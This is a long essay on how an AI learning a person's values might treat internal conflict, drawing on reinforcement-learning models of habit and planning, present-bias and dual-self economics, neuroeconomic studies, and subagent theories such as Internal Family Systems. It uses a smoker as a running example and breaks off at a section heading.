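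On this account, slow thinking is a series of quick processes, not a second agent. The smoker's deliberation about quitting was one such series, and some of the same processes may be at work on Friday. Her mind may still have parts, which Sotala describes in a larger model, but they don't correspond to "fast" and "slow". One reader of Sotala's essay reported using the two-system picture as "scientific validation" for a coercive attitude towards themselves. An AI that took System 2 to be the real person could treat the smoker the same way, by dismissing any desire she hasn't reasoned about.

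### Two ways to score a lever

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn which actions to take from rewards, describes a more exactly defined pair of processes. *Model-free learning* keeps a running score for each action but no record of what the action leads to. *Model-based planning* learns what each action leads to and uses this to score the actions when it's time to choose. Researchers commonly identify model-free learning with habit and model-based planning with deliberate, goal-directed action.

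Write *Q(s, a)* for the score of action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, a standard model-free rule changes the score as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there (it is zero if nothing follows), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The quantity in square brackets is the *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the old score implied. Many neuroscientists think the brain chemical dopamine carries this signal. Suppose a lever starts with a score of 0, each press brings food worth 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. The score rises to 1 after one press and 1.9 after two, and gets close to 10 after many.

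Planning updates a model of the world instead. It keeps an estimate *T(s, a, s′)* of the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. A simple update for the situation that actually followed is

T(s, a, s′) ← T(s, a, s′) + η[1 − T(s, a, s′)],

where η is another learning rate. The estimates for all the other situations shrink by a factor of 1 − η, so that the probabilities still add up to one. Planning also learns *R(s)*, the reward in each final situation. When it's time to choose, it calculates

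Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′),

summing over the possible next situations and using *R* as the score of a final one.

### Making the food worthless

Psychologists tell the two processes apart with *devaluation* experiments. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then make the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Then they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn the food's new value by pressing. Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two early theories of what the rat learned in training. Edward Tolman thought it learned which outcome the lever produces, so it should press less once it no longer wants that outcome. If reward simply strengthens a response, as Edward Thorndike held, the rat should keep pressing.

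Suppose the lever used to earn food worth 10, the food is now worthless, and another action is worth 5. Habit still scores the lever 10, because the rat hasn't pressed it since the food lost its value. Planning follows its model from the lever to the food, finds that the food is worth 0, and scores the lever 0. If the brain mixes the two scores with weight *w* on planning, the lever gets

w × 0 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10(1 − w).

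Both processes score the other action 5, so the mixture does too.

| Weight on planning | Lever | Other action | What the rat does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Presses |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5 | Presses |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 | Takes the other action |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Takes the other action |

The rat's choice flips when the weight passes 0.5, even though the food is worthless to it throughout. An AI that saw only the choices could easily mistake a change in the interaction rule for a change in what the rat wants.

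Real rats show both patterns. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, keeps even extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each process can apparently control the animal without the other, so they are separate parts of the brain's causal structure and not just two ways of describing its choices.

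Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever score it is more certain of, rather than mixing them. In their model, the devalued lever scores either 10 or 0, never a number in between. Planning is more certain early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. A single discovery about the food immediately affects the score of every action that leads to it. But each step of looking ahead adds some error, and after long training that error outweighs the advantage.

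Habit then takes over the lever press, which is two steps from the food because the rat must press and then go to the food tray. The model predicts that planning will keep control of the last step, going to the tray. It also predicts that planning will keep control when two actions earn different foods, because the rat then has less experience with each action. Experiments support both predictions, although the evidence about the tray is weaker.

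### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) looked for both processes in people. Seventeen volunteers each played 201 rounds of a two-step game in a brain scanner. They first chose one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's 30% of the time. On the second screen they chose between two more options and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning drifted throughout the game, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

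The most revealing rounds are those in which a symbol leads to its less usual screen and the volunteer then wins. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one, and the best option on each screen seems to win half the time. A volunteer picks A, lands on blue and wins, which raises their estimate for blue to 60%. Model-free learning raises A's score, because choosing A ended in a win. Planning recommends switching to B, because B is more likely to lead to blue:

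- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Of the 17 volunteers, 14 showed a clear model-free effect in their choices and 10 showed a clear planning effect; 7 showed both. When the researchers fitted a model that mixes the two scores, the median weights were 39% on planning and 61% on model-free learning, which would lead a rat to keep pressing the devalued lever.

The scans were more surprising, because activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched the volunteers' choices. On the standard view, it should have reflected only model-free prediction errors. The researchers suggest that planning may help to train habits, so that habits store the results of planning for later use. If so, the two processes seem less opposed, though the scans can't show whether the mixture comes from one signal or from several in the same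 place.

Later work has made the behavioural result less secure. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look like planning in some versions of the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes a team that worried its volunteers were confused and rewrote the instructions as a story about causes and effects, after which all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. The team then showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of how the game works can appear to combine planning with habit. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect misunderstanding. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers another possibility, that people treat a whole sequence of actions as a single choice.

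The task can also fail to detect planning. In 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reported that neither patients with brain damage nor healthy volunteers showed any sign of model-based planning in a version of the task. But in a harder game, where players try to get four pieces in a row, patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex planned less well.

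Even if the mixture is real, its weights are part of the interaction rule and don't measure how much each process should count. The weights may also change with the situation. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) argues that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use.

The two-step task also measures something different from the habits of overtrained rats. Daw and colleagues found no drift towards habit over the 201 rounds, and a score that changes after every win is not much like a routine that persists after it stops being useful. So it is hard to know how the task bears on addiction. In the 2025 study *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with more severe alcohol use disorder didn't rely significantly less on planning than people with a mild form. That result, from a fairly small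 sample, gives little support to the idea that addiction is simply habit overriding planning.

### What a habit might want

There are three ways to describe the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. Its habit might value pressing for its own sake. The habit might share the planner's values but have an outdated estimate of how much reward pressing brings. Or the habit might have no values and only repeat what the rat has done before.

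Daw, Niv and Dayan's model treats the habit as an outdated estimate. They contrast this with economic theories in which impulsive influences interfere with a more rational system, an idea researchers have also tested by imaging the brains of people making impatient choices. In the 2005 model, habit and planning are both "pursuing identical rational ends", so the model predicts that experience will end their disagreement. Suppose planning has a weight of 0.4 and the rat now gets the worthless food every time it presses. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit's score for the lever falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1. The mixed score falls from 6 to 5.4 and then to 4.86, which is below the other action's score of 5, so the rat switches after two presses.

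But the idea that both processes have the same ends is an assumption of the model, which gives them the same rewards to learn from. If a rat ignores devaluation in a test without food, its behavior is consistent with that assumption but doesn't confirm it.

Other work suggests that some habits have no values. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In one part of the striatum, dopamine seemed to signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly the situation predicted that it would do it. A simple learning rule based on this signal is

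H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 − H(s, a)]

for the action taken, where *H* is the strength of the tendency to repeat it. Reward appears nowhere in the rule. The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds. It didn't respond significantly to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. Artificially stimulating dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the choice they had just made in response to that sound.

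Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that this lets an animal fall back on a "default policy of what you’ve done in the past". The mechanism stabilises choices that another, reward-based system has already found, but can't learn to pursue rewards by itself.

If each press brings worthless food, an outdated estimate of the value of pressing falls, but a habit of this kind gets stronger because the rat is repeating the action. Something else, such as the planner, would have to stop the rat from pressing.

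In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that once a person has formed a habit, the context brings the response to mind directly, without the help of even an implicit goal. They also warn against assuming that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals, since habits and goals can interact.

If a rat with a habit of pressing a lever valued pressing for its own sake, it should learn new ways to get to the lever or give up other things for it, as well as press when the lever is in front of it. A finding mentioned by Daw and colleagues comes close to this. Animals can learn a new action to receive a signal that used to accompany a reward, even after the reward has lost its value. Daw and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain stored a value for the signal itself. So an outdated stored value can motivate new behaviour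 and look like a goal, at least for a while. If the signal were a real goal, the animal would keep pursuing it after learning that it no longer leads to anything else the animal wants.

### A test of differing goals

When we're trying to learn a person's values, we should count two processes as two subagents only if they have different goals, not just different methods or information. Suppose an AI looking after the rat treated the rat's two scores for the lever, 10 and 0, as the wishes of two parties. It might arrange for the rat to keep getting worthless food as a compromise, even though one of the scores is out of date.

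One could object that two agents with the same goal are still two agents. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover and disagree about the treatment. That is a fair point about how to count agents, but it makes no difference to the person's values. If both have the utility function *u*, then any weighted average of their utilities is

w × u + (1 − w) × u = u,

so there is nothing for an aggregation rule to settle. What the doctors need is better evidence about the treatment.

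One way to test whether two processes have different goals is to give them the same information, with as much time and experience as they need to use it, and see whether they still rank the options differently. If they agree, they differed only in information or method. If they still disagree, and each adjusts its behaviour to get what it favours, they have different goals. A pure tendency to repeat actions doesn't count as having a goal, because it may conflict with the planner indefinitely without aiming at anything.

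Most experiments so far don't directly test whether habit and planning reflect different values. Devaluation tests run without food show whether behaviour depends on up-to-date information about outcomes, and lesion studies show that different parts of the brain support habit and planning. More direct evidence would come from finding out which rewards train each process, and whether the two still conflict after the animal has experienced the new outcome.

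Separate machinery can also look as though it has separate goals when it doesn't. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an artificial agent that maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)].

*R* is the total reward, π₀ is a simple default policy, and π is a more complex policy that can override it. *L* is the description length, and λ sets its weight. The agent therefore tries to earn rewards while keeping its default simple and departing from it as little as possible. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one place came up more often in training. The intact agent followed the cue. When the researchers removed the complex policy, the agent always went to the more common place. It did so because the default policy had compressed the past choices of an agent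 that was following the cue, not because the default policy valued that place. Similarly, the objective of the critic in Jørgensen and colleagues' work was a poor guide to the goal of the whole system.

The smoker is a harder case than the rat, because her cigarettes haven't lost their value the way the food has. Each one still delivers nicotine, which keeps the habit's score high. The damage to her health comes decades later, too late to have much effect on a score learned mostly from what happens next. If a cigarette made her ill within minutes, the score would probably fall, as it can when a rat repeatedly gets food it has come to find disgusting. To that extent, her habit differs from her planner only in what it can learn. But she may also want to quit because she hates being dependent on anything, and that might never affect the rewards that train the habit, however quickly the consequences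 came. If so, the conflict would remain even after the habit had learned everything it could, and her craving could pass the test.

The nicotine patch test that could distinguish the slip model from the coalition model is also a devaluation experiment, because a patch reduces the value of nicotine roughly as a full stomach reduces the value of food. If she still smokes as readily as before, she is probably following a routine, and there is little reason to assign the craving any utilities. If she switches to gum, her craving is responding to the current value of a cigarette, which strengthens the case for a subagent.

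## Impulsive and patient selves

The harm from a cigarette comes years after the pleasure, and delay can make a person's preferences conflict even when no habit is involved. Suppose someone values rewards today in full and multiplies the value of all later rewards by 0.6, however long the delay. If she can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, she compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9 and takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 in a year and 15 in a year and a day, she compares 6 with 9 and chooses the 15. But when the year is up, the 10 is available immediately, so she will switch to it if she still can.

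This is a *preference reversal*, and it is caused by *present bias*, the extra weight a person gives to whatever is available now. Impatience alone doesn't cause a reversal. Someone who multiplied a reward's value by 0.6 for each day of delay would also take 10 today over 15 tomorrow, since the 15 would be worth only 9 to her. With both rewards a day further off, she would compare 6 with 5.4. The ratio is the same however long the wait, so she never changes her mind. An AI that is learning a person's values therefore has to explain the change of mind as well as the impatience. Researchers have explained it with one agent, with two agents acting at once, and with a series of agents over time.

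### One self, two selves or many

The unitary explanation is that she is one agent with an unusual way of discounting the future. Her 0.6 multiplier fits *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of *u* after a delay of *t* days is worth βδᵗu today. The multiplier β applies once to every future reward, and δ is the ordinary discount for each day of delay (here β is 0.6 and δ is 1). *Hyperbolic* discounting instead uses the smoother curve u/(1 + kt), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5 today, so she takes 10 today. If the 10 is two days away and the 15 is three days away, they are worth 3.33 and 3.75, so she waits for the 15.

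*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977) models a person as two selves existing at the same time, a *doer* who cares only about the present and a farsighted *planner* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). In the example, the doer compares 10 now with nothing now. The planner compares 10 with 15 and has to restrain the doer to get the 15.

In an essay for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses the model to explain why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. A single agent with consistent preferences can't gain from losing an option, since she could have left the nuts alone. In the model, removing the bowl helps the planner because the doer can no longer eat the nuts.

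In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie treats the self as a population of successive selves who bargain over time. Later selves won't want what today's self wants for them, and today's self can't bind them. But she can treat today's choice as a test case, assuming that if she gives in now, she will probably give in next time. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against her own future states of motivation.

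Suppose the choice between 10 at once and 15 a day later will come up again next month. With the multiplier of 0.6, the four combinations have these values for today's self:

| Today | Next month | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the 10 | Wait for the 15 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Wait for the 15 | Wait for the 15 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Take the 10 | Take the 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Wait for the 15 | Take the 10 | 9 + 6 = 15 |

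She would most like to take the 10 today and be patient next month. But if she expects to make the same choice next month as today, only the outcomes worth 18 and 16 are realistic, so she waits. The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is loose, because next month's self can't reward or punish today's, so each self has to cooperate for the sake of later selves.

Ainslie calls the resolutions that come out of this bargaining *personal rules*. The smoker's rule might be never to smoke, even in company. A friend's birthday is dangerous because she can treat it as an exception that predicts nothing about other Fridays, which brings the 19 back within reach. Her behaviour could also change completely without any change in what her selves want. If she has lapsed so often that one more cigarette no longer seems to predict anything, she has no reason to hold out. An AI would be wrong to infer different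 values from her abstinent years and her smoking years.

### A game with the same answer as one decision

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, modelled the conflict as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Each short-run self lives for one period and cares only about that period. The long-run self moves first in every period and can alter what the short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the pleasure of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now prefers.

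The long-run self can foresee how the short-run self will respond, so in effect it picks the action and pays for it. Fudenberg and Levine assume that self-control always costs something and is always possible, along with two more technical conditions. They prove that every equilibrium of the game is then equivalent to the solution of a problem with only one decision maker, who maximises the expected value of

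Σ δᵗ[u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)].

Here *u(a)* is the pleasure that action *a* gives in its own period, and *C(a)* is the cost of getting the short-run self to take it. In the simplest version, this cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure she gives up:

C(a) = c[max u(a′) − u(a)].

She again chooses between 10 now and 15 later, with no other discounting. If she waits, she forgoes 10 of immediate pleasure, which reduces the value of waiting from 15 to 15 − 10*c*. Taking the 10 is worth 10, so she takes it when *c* is more than 0.5. When both rewards are in the future, she forgoes nothing now, so nothing is subtracted and she chooses the 15. The multiplier of 0.6 corresponds to a *c* of 2/3, which makes waiting worth 15 − 6.67 = 8.33.

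Fudenberg and Levine's decision maker keeps the same objective throughout, whereas the composite made by stacking a coalition's parts has a utility function that can switch whenever control shifts. The objective can stay the same because the two selves enjoy the same things to the same degree and differ only in how much they care about the future. Fudenberg and Levine accept that one could equally well describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. The smoker's planning and craving parts rank her options in opposite orders, so the theorem covers them only if they disagree because one cares more about the future than the other.

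The model predicts that people will try to avoid temptation rather than fight it. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a person decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. She can't spend anything at the bank, so being patient there takes no self-control, and she withdraws only what she means to spend. If she then unexpectedly receives a little cash in the club, she spends all of it, whereas she would save most of the same sum if it were added to her bank account.

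One weakness is that the model's predictions depend a good deal on how long a period lasts. If the 10 arrives a minute after she chooses it, it tempts a short-run self who lives for an hour but not one who lives for thirty seconds. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledged that their standard model was too sensitive to timing, and showed that the problem goes away if the short-run self is not completely myopic. The two selves then differ only in how patient they are. Shefrin (2025) argues that the evidence fits the original planner-doer model better than game-theoretic models, though he co-developed the planner-doer model and so has a stake in the comparison.

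### Looking for two systems in the brain

Fudenberg and Levine cited a 2004 experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues as evidence that the two selves correspond to something in the brain. McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the delays from none to six weeks. Three regions (the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex) were more active when one option was money today than when both options were delayed. Regions at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active for every choice. When people could have had money today but chose to wait, these regions were more active than the first three. McClure and colleagues inferred that a system for immediate rewards competes with a system that weighs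 rewards at any delay.

But people value money today more than money later, so a region that tracked the value of *every* reward would also be more active when people were offered money today. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, separated the two possibilities by fixing the immediate reward at $20 and varying only the delayed reward, from $20.25 to $110 and from six hours to 180 days. A region that tracked the value of only immediate rewards should respond the same way to all of these choices.

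Kable and Glimcher first used three sessions of choices to estimate how steeply each volunteer discounted the future. The most patient preferred $21 in a month to $20 now, while the most impulsive preferred $20 now to $68 in a month. (Even that volunteer's discount curve implies waiting a day for 50% more, so 0.6 is an extreme multiplier for money.) Ten of the twelve volunteers had stable enough preferences to be scanned. In the same three regions, activity rose and fell with how much the delayed reward was worth to that person. On average, the discount rate that best fitted the brain activity matched the one that fitted the person's choices, whereas an impulsive system should have discounted more steeply than the person did. Kable and Glimcher concluded that they had falsified the two-system hypothesis.

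The researchers have a strong case against a system that responds only to immediate rewards, but a weaker one against a system that merely favours them. In regions they selected because activity there tracked subjective value, the activity discounted delayed rewards significantly less steeply than the supposed impulsive system would. In regions they selected without that bias, the gap was about as large but not statistically significant. They also didn't include choices between two delayed rewards, and they point out that people who follow a simple cut-off rule might show different brain activity.

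A single value signal could also be the output of two systems. Suppose one system counts future rewards in full, the other multiplies them by 0.2, and the brain averages the two. The first system values a reward of 15 tomorrow at 15 and the second values it at 3, for an average of 9. For a reward of 10 tomorrow, the average is 6. One agent with a multiplier of 0.6 would assign the same values, so a researcher whose scanner detected only the average couldn't tell the two descriptions apart. Kable and Glimcher found that an average of a steep and a shallow discount curve described their volunteers' choices as well as a single hyperbolic curve did.

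Some people may not reverse their preferences at all. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, gave ten people between 576 and 720 choices and found behaviour that fitted neither the normative model nor models of inner conflict. Their subtitle, *Now or Just as Soon as Possible?*, suggests instead that people favour the soonest available reward, even if it is weeks away. Such a person could choose the 10 over the 15 whether the 10 was available today or in a year.

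### Newer evidence

Later results have mostly favoured the single value signal. One exception is *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), which found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala differed between immediate and delayed rewards, but not between rewards 10 days and 100 days away. This supports McClure and colleagues, but the participants weren't choosing between the rewards and may have ignored the length of the delay.

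Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, including Kable, pooled 80 studies with 3,235 participants in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (2026). If one system favors early rewards and another favors late ones, comparing impulsive and patient choices should reveal both. The comparison didn't reliably reveal them, even with 14 sets of results for impulsive choices and 24 for patient ones. Looking for activity that tracked subjective value worked much better, and identified the striatum in 62.5% of studies. The lateral prefrontal regions responded reliably to the task itself and to difficult choices, which suggests that they help with hard problems in general rather than favor patience. Choices that included an immediate reward produced extra activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, but both theories predict that.

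An earlier meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), did find consistent activity for impulsive choices, mostly in regions that also track subjective value. Patient choices again showed no consistent activity.

These studies only measure brain activity, so experiments that alter it are especially useful. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* (2026), electrical stimulation of a lateral prefrontal region affected how people imagined other times and remembered their intentions, but not how they discounted delayed rewards. This is some evidence against the idea that a patient self resides there, though one null result from one kind of stimulation can't rule it out.

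Patience may depend on how well a person can picture the future. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) used magnetic stimulation and concluded that this region helps people wait by keeping their attention on their own future outcomes. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* (2026) compared 22 patients with 17 healthy people and found that the patients were more impatient for both money and food. Tissue loss in two regions statistically accounted for part of the difference. The researchers link these regions to emotional salience and to projecting oneself into other situations. The sample is small, but if some impatience comes from difficulty picturing the future, it looks more like missing information than like a rival agent.

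### Is there a single scale of value?

Kable and Glimcher's value signal is part of a larger theory. In 2012, Levy and Glimcher argued that the brain compares very different goods on a single scale, a *common currency*. If so, the smoker's brain might encode how much an evening's smoking is worth relative to a month of easier breathing, and an AI could measure this.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends the theory. The ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex respond to goods as different as food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. Their response grows with the value of the good, and it predicts how people will trade one good against another. Recordings from monkeys also support the theory. They have revealed single neurons that encode the subjective value of delayed rewards, as *Multiregional representations of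 intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) notes. Sripada adds that without a common scale, a brain would need a separate rule for every possible trade-off and would have to revise many of those rules whenever one good changed.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain routinely works this way. A thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to put a number on either, because only the orange will help. People can also use rules of thumb, such as comparing options on one feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Brain activity that correlates with value may reflect attention or a planned movement. Different ways of eliciting people's values also give inconsistent answers, which Hayden and Niv take as a sign that people construct preferences when they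 choose instead of looking them up.

They also argue that a system can learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. A good player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time, and those probabilities are tendencies to act, not values. Sripada replies that the player must have learned them by adding up rewards of different kinds, and so used a common scale during learning even if the player doesn't use it during the game. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, still lists as unresolved the question of whether choices always require an overall value.

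If Hayden and Niv are right, an AI that scanned the smoker for the value of a cigarette might find no such number until she had to choose, and the result would depend on how the choice was put to her. If Sripada is right, her competing systems may share a common currency, but it would measure how much influence her craving has when it competes with her plan. That makes it part of the interaction rule, whereas a coalition attribution needs a common currency for its aggregation rule.

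### A preference, an error or a second party

An AI should normally respect impatience that never leads to a reversal. Someone who discounts future rewards at a constant, steep rate doesn't change her preferences as time passes, and only an outsider thinks she should wait. Reversals are harder to handle because whatever the AI does will go against something the person wants at some point.

One could treat present bias as an error and serve the preference she has when both rewards are far away. Fudenberg and Levine's model gives a different picture of the same choices, because resisting temptation has a real cost. With *c* at 2/3, the two readings give her these results:

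| What happens | If present bias is an error | If self-control has a cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes the 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She resists and gets the 15 | 15 | 8.33 |
| Only the 15 was ever on offer | 15 | 15 |

Suppose the 10 is the pleasure of smoking on Friday and the 15 is the later benefit of not smoking. An assistant that nagged the smoker to resist cigarettes on the terrace would help her if her impatience is an error, but harm her if self-control is itself unpleasant. Taking her to the cinema is better in both cases, as long as being there doesn't set off the same craving.

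Correcting a mistaken belief about one's own future patience can also lead to a worse choice. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 1999) distinguishes *naive* people, who expect to be patient in future, from *sophisticated* people, who foresee that they won't be. Suppose a person can collect only one reward, worth 10 on Monday, 15 on Tuesday, 22 on Wednesday or 33 on Thursday, and multiplies any later reward by 0.6, however long the delay. If she is naive, she waits on Monday and Tuesday because she expects to hold out for the 33, which is worth 19.8 to her. On Wednesday she prefers the 22 and takes it. If she is sophisticated, she foresees on Monday that she would take the 15 on Tuesday rather than wait for the 22. That 15 is worth only 9 to her on Monday, so she takes the 10.

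If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would take the 22 on Wednesday, so on Tuesday she would compare 15 with 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 and take the 15. She foresees this too, so on Monday she compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9 and takes the 10. An assistant that told her the truth about her future choices but did nothing about the bias would have left her 12 worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small bias can severely harm only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate, and only naive people when costs are immediate.

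Whether to consult the impatient self as a second party depends on what that self wants. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self already counts the pleasure of every short-run self, including Friday's, so giving Friday's self a separate vote would count her pleasure twice. But Ainslie's successive selves disagree about the same rewards on the same dates, so his model leaves more for an aggregation rule to settle. Monday's self finds it easy to be patient about Friday partly because she won't be the one giving anything up, so an AI shouldn't side with her just because she is calm.

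Thaler's guests suggest a better check. They were glad the cashews were gone when they would otherwise have been eating them, so the selves who lost the nuts approved of the loss. If the smoker is at the cinema on Friday and is still glad to be there when she would have been smoking, the assistant has little reason to think it has wronged anyone. Her approval would count for less if the craving part exists but stays silent when nobody nearby is smoking.

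## Models of the person as a set of parts

Whether the smoker's craving still exists when nobody around her is smoking depends on what kind of thing a part is. The theories of habit and impatience divide a person into two parts in most conflicts. Other theories describe the whole person as a set of parts, and they explain in more detail what each part wants and how it gets it.

### A society of simple processes

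In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as many small processes, none of which can think by itself. He called these processes agents, though most have no beliefs or goals, and groups of them agencies. A child's agency for building towers, for example, consists of processes that find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Another agency is for knocking the tower down, and both belong to a larger one for playing with blocks.

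If the builder and the wrecker keep fighting, the agency above them weakens relative to its own rivals, such as hunger. So either one side wins quickly or the child gives up on the blocks and goes to eat.

Agencies also influence each other indirectly. Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a passage in which Minsky, bored and sleepy at work, imagined that a rival called Professor Challenger was about to solve his problem. Anger kept him working, even though the problem had never interested Challenger. Minsky wrote that "my agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep". He thought that evolution must have removed direct control over sleep, because a person who could switch it off would soon wear out their body.

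Minsky used his anger at Challenger only to stay awake, but an AI that recorded every strong motive as a value would have concluded that he badly wanted to beat Challenger.

### Exiles, managers and firefighters

The parts in Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s, are much more like people. In an interview with Kseib (2021), *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, Schwartz described them as natural "sub-personalities" that we are born with, and that trauma can force into harmful roles. Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) describes three of these roles:

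- *Exiles* hold memories of painful events that the person couldn't cope with at the time.
- *Managers* try to arrange the person's life so that nothing brings those memories back. Someone with painful memories of rejection may have a manager that keeps them from asking anyone out.
- *Firefighters* act once the pain has surfaced, and try to numb it or distract from it, for instance with drink.

A part gains control by *blending*, so that the person experiences its thoughts and feelings as their own, or even as plain facts. The therapist helps the client unblend, perhaps by having them picture the part some distance away and ask about its worries. If the managers and firefighters can be persuaded to allow it, the client then turns to the exile and shows it that the old danger has passed. The conflict ends when the protective parts, with nothing left to guard against, take on better roles.

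IFS also holds that everyone has a *Self*, which is calm, curious and compassionate and isn't one of the parts. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, which itself uses IFS, calls the idea of an undamaged, ever-present Self a "substantive and debatable claim". Sotala's explanation assumes less, because he thinks that being "in Self" is the state a mind returns to when no subagent is overriding the others. If Schwartz is right, an AI could look for the smoker's Self and ask what it wants, but if Sotala is right, the AI could find her in that state only when none of her parts is alarmed.

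### Votes in a workspace

Sotala first dismissed Internal Family Systems (IFS) as nonsense, but later tried to show that ordinary machine learning could produce something like it. He combined IFS with *global workspace theory*, which holds that many brain systems work in parallel but share a small workspace, whose contents are roughly what the person is conscious of. *Embodiment and the Inner Life* describes a connective core in the brain that turns this parallel activity into "a serial procession of thoughts".

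Sotala's example is a robot that must avoid damage. It stores the situations that led to damage and learns to sound an alarm in similar ones. For each alarm, a manager learns to avoid whatever sets it off, and a firefighter learns to get the robot away once the alarm has gone off. A planner looks for the most rewarding action but has only a few votes.

At each step, the subagents submit feelings, images or intentions to the workspace, and those that submit the same thing in effect vote for it. The system picks one submission at random, with a probability proportional to its votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

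Suppose that "several" means three, and that on the terrace the smoker's craving puts 6 votes behind lighting up, her planner puts 2 behind refusing, and 2 go to the conversation. At home, the craving has 1 vote out of 5. If an intention has a share *p* of the votes, the average number of steps until it has held the workspace three times in a row is

(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³).

That gives about 9 steps on the terrace and 155 at home. If her planner had 4 votes on the terrace instead of 2, she would last 14 steps on average. In this model, the planner can only delay the cigarette, so going home early would help her more than trying harder.

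Anything that interrupts the intention, even a friend's joke, resets the count. A part can therefore block an action by supporting something else, without the formal veto that members of a veto committee have. In one of Sotala's examples, a manager that wants to stop the robot from poking a hot stove learns to vote for cooking dinner, because this crowds out a curious subagent's wish to poke the stove.

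Sotala cites a model of real brains in which different systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that let one action through and suppress the rest. He argues that the brain gives more weight to systems with more important concerns, so the result resembles an expected utility calculation. But on his account, evolution and culture shaped those weights to favour genetic fitness on average. The smoker may not care about her genetic fitness, so these weights are part of her interaction rule.

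### What the craving might be after

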